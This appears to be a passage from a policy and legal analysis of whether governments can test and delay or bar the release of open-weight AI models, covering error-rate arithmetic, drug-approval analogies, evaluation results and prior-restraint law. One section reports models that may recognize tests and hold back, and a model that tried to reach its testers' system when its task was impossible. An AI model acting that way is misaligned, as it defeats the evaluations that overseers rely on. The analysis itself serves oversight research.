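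China comes closer to requiring prior approval. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's clearance before launching chatbots in mainland China. The review focuses more on permitted content, including political content, than on whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. The measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt research and development that does not reach that public. They are poorly suited to a company that posts model weights for programmers around the world.

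The table compares the American and European measures. A dash marks a point that the published summaries of a proposal leave open.

| Measure | Trigger | Tester | Clock | If the reviewer is silent | Effect | Appeal | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Developer volunteers a model | Several federal officials | Up to 30 days | Release may proceed | Advisory | None in the order | Left out |
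| SI Force accord | Company's pledge | Auditor the company hires | Hire by December 31, 2026 | Release may proceed | Advisory | None | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's proposal | Most capable models | CAISI | Fixed deadline | Release may proceed | Advisory | — | — |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | Developer | None | Release may proceed | Advisory, apart from the developer's own promises | Courts, over penalties | Covered |
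| Export-control order of June 12 | Reported weakness in safeguards | Not disclosed | None announced | Access stays off | Suspensive | Very limited court review | Cannot recall copies |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private verifier, for the largest developers | Orders last 45 or 90 days | Release may proceed, and orders lapse | Suspensive | Hearing, then federal courts | Covered, but only useful before publication |
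| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Private verifier | — | No release | Prohibitive | — | Covered unless exempted |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or public use | Government evaluators | Most rules start after 18 months | — | Suspensive and prohibitive | — | Covered unless exempted |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Developer, then the Commission | None before launch | Release may proceed | Suspensive, mostly after launch | EU courts | Covered, but cannot recall copies |

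## How reliable must a test be before its result may delay or bar a release?

A government that delays or bars AI models because of test results will stop some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. How much error it can accept depends mostly on how much damage a dangerous release would do. The same fairly good test can justify a pause if the damage would be moderate and a ban if it would be very large. Nobody yet knows the error rates of AI evaluations, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that results depend a good deal on who runs the test and how.

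### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers want to publish 1,000 models, of which 50 (5 percent) are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones, so it flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or 29.6 percent, are dangerous.

Most of the adverse findings are therefore false alarms, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 1 percent of the models were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous. In the original example, 10 of the 865 models that pass the test (1.2 percent) are dangerous.

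Whether a 29.6 percent chance of danger is enough to stop a release depends on how the harm from a dangerous release compares with the benefit of a safe one. Suppose a safe release is worth 10 units, a dangerous one does L units of harm, and an unpublished model is worth nothing. If everyone ignores the test, the average value per model is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × L. If the law bars every flagged model, the average is 0.855 × 10 − 0.01 × L.

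The two responses in between are advice and a hold. Suppose developers follow half of the adverse findings given as advice, whether or not the findings are right. Under a hold, a flagged model waits for one independent retest with the same error rates, and the developer may publish only if the model passes. The wait reduces the value of a safe model from 10 to 9.

| Response to an adverse finding | Safe models published | Dangerous models published | Average value if L = 50 | Average value if L = 500 |
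|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 950 | 50 | 7.00 | −15.50 |
| Advice, heeded half the time | 902.5 | 30 | 7.53 | −5.98 |
| Hold and one retest | 940.5 | 18 | 8.42 | 0.32 |
| Bar | 855 | 10 | 8.05 | 3.55 |

The hold is best when L is 50, and the bar is best when L is 500. The retest clears 85.5 of the 95 safe models that the first test flagged, but it also clears 8 of the 40 dangerous ones. Averaged over all 1,000 models, clearing those safe models adds 0.77 to the value per model, while clearing the dangerous ones subtracts 0.40 if L is 50 and 4.00 if L is 500. The bar becomes better than the hold when L reaches about 96.

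Advisory review never gives the best result, because heeding a random half of the findings gives a result halfway between ignoring them all and barring every flagged model. It would do better if developers could tell which findings were right. They may well know more about their models than the tester does, but they also have the most to gain from deciding that a finding is wrong.

The comparison so far assumes that a hold only sorts models, but a real hold also gives developers time to fix them. If L is 500 and repaired models must pass the retest like any others, the hold is better than the bar only when developers repair about 75 percent of the dangerous models that the first test flagged. That repair rate may be realistic for drug trials, but it is a demanding target for open-weight developers if the defect is that users can remove the safeguards.

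More retests can also make the hold better than the bar. If a flagged model had to pass three independent retests, each adding another 1 in losses from delay, the average value at L = 500 would be 3.87, slightly more than under the bar. But the retests may all miss the same danger, such as a kind of misuse that no tester thought to try. If the three retests always agree, they let through as many dangerous models as a single retest, and the value falls to 0.15.

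The number of attempts matters too. If a developer could repeat the test until its model passed, a dangerous model would pass within three independent retests about half the time.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Barring flagged models is better than ignoring the test if the harm it prevents exceeds the value it destroys. In the example, this means that

catch rate × 0.05 × L > false alarm rate × 0.95 × 10.

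At L = 50, the catch rate must be at least 3.8 times the false alarm rate. The invented test meets this standard, since its catch rate is eight times its false alarm rate. At L = 500, the required ratio is only 0.38. The average untested model then does more harm than good, so even barring half of them by coin toss would be better than publishing them all.

At L = 500 and the same false alarm rate, publishing the models that pass is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 66 percent of the dangerous ones. So when the possible damage is very large, good evidence matters more for allowing a release than for stopping one. Drug approval and reactor licensing likewise put the burden of proof on the applicant.

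L is lower for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw it. If the developer can shut a dangerous model down after a tenth of the damage is done, L falls from 500 to 50, and the best response to the same test result changes from a bar to a hold. In this example, the response changes only if withdrawal prevents at least about 80 percent of the damage, which it may not do if the harm happens within hours.

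L is also lower if people can already download something just as dangerous, which is the argument from marginal risk. Disputes over open-weight models will often be about L rather than the test.

One objection is that the answer depends largely on the value chosen for L, but a regulator that refuses to name a figure still acts as if it had one. A stronger objection is that averages suit repeated, bearable losses. Many useful releases may not make up for one catastrophe, and people who hold that view should stop more models than these figures justify.

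### Setting error rates by the cost of each error

Researchers have done a similar calculation for drugs, using real data. A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck, and the usual statistical threshold limits the chance of this to 2.5 percent. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit should be if it reflected the harm to patients from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than usual.

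An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. It assumes an even chance that the drug works and then minimizes this expected cost:

½ × (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ × (N·c₂·β + γ·n·N·c₂)

The first bracket covers a useless drug. N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm that side effects do to each person, and α is the chance of approving the drug by mistake. The n patients who take it during the trial suffer the side effects whatever the decision. The second bracket covers a drug that works, where c₂ is the harm of going without it and β is the chance of rejecting it by mistake. The last term is the harm from delay. Everyone with the disease waits γ longer for each patient added to the trial.

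Montazerhodjat and Lo took their estimates of harm from a national study of disease, on a scale where 1 means death. They set c₁, the harm from a useless drug's side effects, at 0.07 for every drug. They set c₂, the harm from missing a good drug, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. A patient with pancreatic cancer therefore loses about ten times as much from missing a good drug as from taking a useless one. The weakest step is using the same c₁ for every drug, since cancer drugs are often more toxic than others. A higher c₁ would lower the recommended limit for pancreatic cancer, though probably not to 2.5 percent.

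AI testers can make the same adjustment by flagging models at a lower score. Suppose a stricter version of the invented test catches 95 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30 percent of safe ones. If the law bars flagged models, the stricter version raises the average value at L = 500 from 3.55 to 5.40, but lowers it at L = 50 from 8.05 to about 6.5. A single pass mark for hosted and open-weight models would therefore be too strict for some or too lenient for others. Choosing the right mark would also be harder than it was for drugs, because the drug researchers could estimate harms from records of deaths and disabilities.

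The calculation also treats the share of bad products as fixed, although it depends partly on what applicants stand to gain. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a late-stage drug trial at $200 million. With a 2.5 percent chance of success, a risk-neutral company that knew its drug was useless would run the trial only if approval was worth more than $8 billion. The paper suggests that the FDA might accept weaker evidence for less profitable drugs, because fewer companies would gamble on them. An AI developer pays for the expensive part, training, before the test begins, so the cost of testing probably discourages doubtful applications less.

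### The value of waiting

The economic case for pausing before an irreversible step goes back to 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible environmental damage. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

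Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that an owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn its true value before the second period. In simplified form, the value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term the owner learns the facts and then picks the better option. In the second the owner picks first. The difference can't be negative, because choosing with more information is on average at least as good as choosing with less.

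The same reasoning applies to a flagged model in the invented example. At L = 50, releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.704 × 10 − 0.296 × 50, or about −7.8, so a regulator deciding immediately would refuse. With a perfect retest, the regulator would allow release only if the model was safe, which gives an expected value of 7.04 before subtracting the loss from delay. The imperfect retest has an expected value of 2.74 after subtracting that loss.

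At L = 500, waiting for the same retest has no value. A flagged model that passes it still has an 8.6 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too high at those stakes, so a sensible regulator would refuse release whatever the result. The hold did badly in the table because it required the regulator to release any model that passed.

Fisher points out that waiting is useful only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A hold on an AI model therefore needs a planned test that could change the decision. If the reviewer has no such test, it should decide straight away.

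Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption holds only partly for open-weight models, because outside researchers find many flaws by studying published weights. If publication is the main way to learn, a delay yields less information. Giving the weights to a few trusted testers first would provide some of this information before the public release, at some risk of a leak.

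Delay can itself cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science may avoid wasted spending but lets permanent warming continue. It also cites research suggesting that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had some value. One of the few studies to measure the value of waiting, which looked at Costa Rican forests, found that it mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

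A later theoretical paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, but can also fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### What tests of open-weight models have measured

Researchers would need about 60 models known to be dangerous to confirm, to within ten points either way, that a test catches 80 percent of such models, and nobody has that many. Government testers instead measure how well models do on set tasks and compare the results with those of other models, which shows what a model can do but not how much harm will follow.

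Even comparisons between models depend on which tests are used. CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The developer's own results put it only about two months behind. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

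Developers may choose tests on which their models do well, or train on material that resembles public test questions. CAISI says it chose its tests before it knew the results. Private tests are harder to prepare for, but a developer that fails one may not learn enough to fix the problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks it matched a leading closed model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a second-rank model released seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But a rule that allowed publication only of models at least six months behind the frontier would have barred DeepSeek V4 Pro based on the short tasks and allowed it based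 on the long attack.

The best open-weight model in AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. AISI thinks its figures probably understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so delaying a release has some value even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

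In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. The weights were due to be released by July 27. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time.

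Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably it can do this. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that the model could beat a well-run company's security.

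Whether this was an adverse finding depends on the rule. Kimi K3 would fail a rule that a model must be unable to complete the attack. It is less clear whether it would fail a rule against giving people capabilities they could not already get, because four closed models had completed the same attack, but the only open-weight model offered for comparison was GLM-5.2, which was weaker on these tests. The law would have to set the rule before the test, or the two sides would argue about it with four days left.

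### Testing the version an attacker would use

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how misleading a test of the released version can be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the larger gpt-oss model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On one biology test, the modified version scored above human experts, while the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer.

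The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Overall it was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, which was slightly less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

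OpenAI then published the weights. The favorable finding came from a developer assessing its own product against a threshold it had set, but it was still better evidence than a refusal test would have been. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did.

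OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model's biology scores were no lower than its general ability would predict. A developer that made the same change during a hold might get the same result on the retest.

A worst-case test also goes out of date. Casper and colleagues point out that better techniques can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised, and that researchers don't yet understand how large this hidden capability is in open-weight models. If a second test shows after release that the first was wrong, it is too late to stop the publication of the weights.

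### How long safeguards last

A developer might respond to an adverse finding by adding safeguards designed to survive modification, but the evidence that these work is poor. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes earlier research that repeated the tests of two well-known designs. Small changes to the tests, in some cases just a different random starting point, overturned the favorable conclusions. A test that fixes the attacker's effort can also mislead, because real attackers choose how much effort to put in.

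*TamperBench* (2026) compared several safeguards under a common set of tests and found that most failed. It also found that researchers had used different attacks and different measures of success, which made the safeguards hard to compare. Until testers agree on what "tamper-resistant" means, a regulator could hardly accept it as a cure and should base any finding about open weights on what the model can do without its safeguards.

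Safeguards on hosted models have improved more clearly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours is a modest obstacle, but a hosted model's developer who learns of a workaround can strengthen the safeguards for all users.

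### Models that recognize or cheat on tests

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release testing, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Recognition would matter most for tests of how a model chooses to behave, since good behavior during a suspected test may not continue in ordinary use. It could also distort tests of ability if a model held back. Such a model would pass every retest it recognized, however many the law required, so those retests would not be independent.

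Cheating can push scores in the other direction. AISI built an automated monitor to detect models trying to cheat on its evaluations, and treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one hacking test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing system, and set off a security alert. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that the model failed the task, even though the attempt was probably the more worrying result.

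## Can a government lawfully delay or forbid the publication of weights?

A government can probably delay the publication of model weights for a short, fixed period, but an American court would be much less likely to accept an open-ended ban. This depends largely on whether publishing weights counts as speech, which the courts have not decided. If it does, the government may have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas drug companies and reactor owners must themselves prove that their drugs and reactors are safe.

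### Why a permit to publish is harder to defend

A government imposes a *prior restraint* when it bans expression, or requires a permit for it, before publication. Courts let the government require permits to sell drugs because Congress may regulate commerce for almost any sensible reason, but the First Amendment to the US Constitution gives speech much stronger protection.

The presumption against prior restraint goes back to England's licensing laws, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, and many American founders, like the jurist William Blackstone, rejected the practice. In that 1931 case, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges close scandalous newspapers. The Court added that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

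The usual alternative is to punish people after they publish. The public then sees the work and a court decides whether it broke the law, both of which a censor can prevent. But punishment is a poor substitute when the harm comes from copies of a file that nobody can recall. This is the best argument for treating dangerous weights as an exception.

Courts let the government block publication in advance only in narrow circumstances. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to apply that standard if the government classifies AI research. They think a licensing system for models would face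 a less demanding test, as long as it included procedural safeguards.

### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

Those safeguards come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required a state board to approve every film before it could be shown. The state convicted a Baltimore theatre owner for showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, though it admitted that the film would have received a licence. The Court reversed the conviction because the law gave speech too little protection from the censors.

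The Court held that a film board must, within a short, fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing. The board must also prove that the law does not protect the film. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only keep things as they are, for as short a time as possible. The final court decision must come promptly.

Maryland's law set no deadline for the board. An exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to sue, and the film could not be shown in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but the Supreme Court thought many exhibitors would drop a film rather than go to court.

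*Freedman* left the number of days open. In a 1971 case about obscene pictures seized by customs officers, the Supreme Court allowed the government 14 days to go to court and another 60 for the court to decide. *Freedman* also allowed film censorship to continue. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, every remaining censoring state except Maryland gave it up within two years. Maryland rewrote its law and continued until 1981.

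A short suspensive review could meet these requirements. For example, a regulator could have 30 days to test a model and then have to either let the developer publish or ask a judge for an order, much like the waiting period for mergers. A clinical hold is less suitable, because the FDA can keep a trial stopped without going to court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fall in between, because they expire but the developer has to be the one to go to court. A rule that kept weights unpublished until an agency approved them, with no deadline, would repeat Maryland's mistakes.

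The Court also suggested letting distributors submit films early enough for a judge to rule before opening night. AI developers could submit models early too. But a judge can watch a film in an evening, whereas a dispute over a model may depend on how testers modified it and whether they tried hard enough. A rushed hearing might then leave the judge relying on the regulator's experts, which would weaken the independent check that *Freedman* was meant to provide.

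*Freedman* might not apply. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards because the permit rule was *content-neutral*, meaning it did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Mark and Scher think safety testing could also be content-neutral if it tests for dangerous conduct, such as a model's attempts to gain power. They accept that a court might disagree if the tests check whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon.

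The distinction also affects how strong the government's reasons must be. A content-neutral rule usually faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important public interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. A content-based rule faces *strict scrutiny*, which requires it to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Governments often lose under strict scrutiny.

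### From encryption code to gun files

The argument that code is speech began in disputes over encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and publishing it online could require a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the program and his paper about it.

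Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use *source code*, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. The ruling has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny but did not decide whether the government could require a licence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the law targeted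 what the program did. A developer could therefore lose a challenge to a ban on publishing weights even if courts treat weights as speech.

The latest cases concern files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. The company settled an earlier dispute with the federal government, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026). In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued.

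Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the court held that the First Amendment does not cover code with a purely functional use. Anyone who claims protection must show that the code expresses something in the way people use it. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

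The court rejected the idea that code is speech merely because people can learn from it. It borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free speech right to do it. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech, because the company's complaint said too little about what the files contained and the company had declined a chance to add more. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concludes that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code, provided judges find it expressive.

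The company also argued that the law was too vague because it covers files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The court disagreed because the law applies only to a narrow class of digital models. The same wording would be much harder to defend in a law about AI, because almost any capable general-purpose model may be used to help make a weapon.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a program's function matters. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit first accepted that the code was speech and then considered its function in deciding whether the government could restrict it. In the Third Circuit, a purely functional program gets no protection as speech. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition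 on November 25, after the Court asked for a response. The Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

### Are weights more like a book or a machine?

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them as prose or source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) compares them to *object code*, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer runs. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something. On this view, the government could restrict the weights without restricting the research paper or the training code.

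The comparison has less legal support than it seems to. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because it had no evidence about how people use object code to communicate. Mark and Scher, who also rely on the comparison, nevertheless read the case as denying protection. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covered object code when programmers shared it with one another. Researchers study published weights and report what they find, so a developer could show at least some expressive use.

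The best case for First Amendment protection of weights is *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024). Paradis argues that a language model's weights are data rather than instructions, and that the data represent a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection, and the Supreme Court protects that kind of editorial choice. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis limits his claim to language models, and treats a protein-folding model like any other scientific data.

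Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that weights are unreadable. A digital photograph is unreadable too until software decodes it, but it is still expression. Defense Distributed makes a similar argument about its gun files, which it calls "mere information stores" that do nothing until someone runs other software.

Unlike model weights, however, a photograph file decodes into a picture that somebody chose to show. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that developers build general-purpose models to say almost anything, including things neither the developer nor the user believes. That makes it hard to identify what a developer is saying by publishing a model. Choosing training data may be expressive, but a law against releasing models that can help make biological weapons is not aimed at that choice.

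Both developers and users have rights. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that its object code is not speech, and that limits on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He replies that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This is less convincing for someone who needs to run a model privately or retrain it for an unusual language. He also accepts that publishing weights could be protected as a protest, for example against AI regulation, though the government might still win under intermediate scrutiny.

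Courts have only begun to consider whether a model's outputs are speech. According to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that they are, and the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs deserve protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on the rights of listeners, which do not depend on whether a machine can be a speaker. If courts accept that argument, restrictions on weights will be harder to defend, even if the weights themselves are not speech.

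Salib and colleagues, defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, think a limit on releasing dangerous weights would survive intermediate scrutiny. They compare such a limit to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. In their view, a real safety test does not become unconstitutional just because no developer can yet pass it. It would be different if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

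That last claim matters for open weights, because if users can remove any model's safeguards, a real safety test could amount to a ban on publishing capable models. The government would then need good evidence that the danger is real and that a narrower rule or a shorter delay would not be enough.

Mark and Scher think national security could be a strong enough reason. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They expect courts to be more receptive to fears about biological weapons than to fears about losing control of AI. But *Holder* is an imperfect precedent. The law in that case covered help given to particular groups, not independent speech, and a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

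The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that export controls on AI models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption. It objected especially to rules imposed on one company without clear standards, but accepted that the risks might eventually justify limited regulation. Clear standards and quick access to a judge would partly answer that objection, and would help the government even if courts decided that weights were not speech.

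### Stopping dangerous information

The closest American precedent for stopping a publication because of catastrophic risk is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade it, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Act supported the order because it treats certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never seen a government document.

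The order lasted about six months. The author had worked largely from public sources, and during the case a researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September a newspaper published a letter with much of the same material. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine printed the article. The case shows that one judge was willing to block the publication of dangerous technical information, but it is weak authority. It also shows that such an order can quickly become pointless if other people have the same information.

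Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it without limit. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many on inventions the government paid for.

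In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had invented an encryption device, then withdrew it after his university protested. Courts have rarely considered whether the secrecy-order system violates the First Amendment. The system would not cover most open-weight models, because a developer can publish a model without applying for a patent. Its most relevant feature for AI is compensation, since neither the FDA nor the NRC pays an applicant for a delay.

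After *Bernstein*, the government replaced most licensing of public encryption code with a notice requirement. From 2000, anyone who posted such source code had to email its web address to the government but did not have to wait for a reply. Since March 2021, the requirement has applied only to code that uses non-standard cryptography, meaning secret or proprietary methods that no recognized standards body has approved. A notice rule for weights would probably raise few constitutional problems, but if developers could give notice on the day of release, officials would have no time to act before the weights were public.

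Export law exempts published software to protect free access to information, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 export-control order. The essay considers weights themselves probably a controllable technology, so whether the government can restrict their publication may depend heavily on this exemption. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Biden administration left open weights out of its January 2025 rule because it judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", but that judgment could change. In 2020 the Commerce Department narrowed the exemption for certain gun files that were ready for a 3D printer, so an intention to publish a file does not always put it beyond export control.

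Advice can also delay publication if the publisher chooses to heed it. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals delayed publishing the papers, although the board had no power to forbid publication.

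Officials struggled to find a way to give the details only to researchers who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and new information, and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The delay gave the board time to consider the information that changed its mind. But a plan for limited access has to be ready before the review starts, and this also applies to sharing weights with approved testers.

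### European law

The American government only gave advice about Fouchier's paper, but the Dutch government required him to get a licence to send it to an American journal. It said that sending the paper was an export under European Union rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. Fouchier disagreed but applied for a licence, which he received in April 2012. A Dutch court ruled the next year that he had needed one, even though the rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

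Europe has no close equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraint. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are based in law, serve an aim such as public safety, and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges therefore focus less on whether something counts as speech than on whether the restriction is proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 10 to the means of transmitting information as well as its content. A developer might find Article 10 easier to invoke than the First Amendment, although a government might find a delay easier to justify under it.

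Some national constitutions are stricter. Under Article 7 of the Dutch constitution, nobody needs prior permission to publish thoughts or opinions in print, though Fouchier still had to apply for an export licence. In a 2012 case about Turkey's blocking of websites, the European Court said that prior restraints need a legal framework with tight limits on their scope and effective review by a court. This standard resembles *Freedman*, but it does not require the government to start the lawsuit.

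The European Court's best-known ruling on prior restraint concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. In 1986 English courts stopped two newspapers from printing his allegations. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and copies soon reached Britain, but the ban continued for more than a year afterwards. The European Court accepted the ban up to the end of July 1987 and held that it violated Article 10 after that, because the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a European government could defend a delay while a developer held the only copies of a dangerous model, but would have a much weaker case once people could download a comparable model from another country.

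## Which features would carry over to open-weight models?

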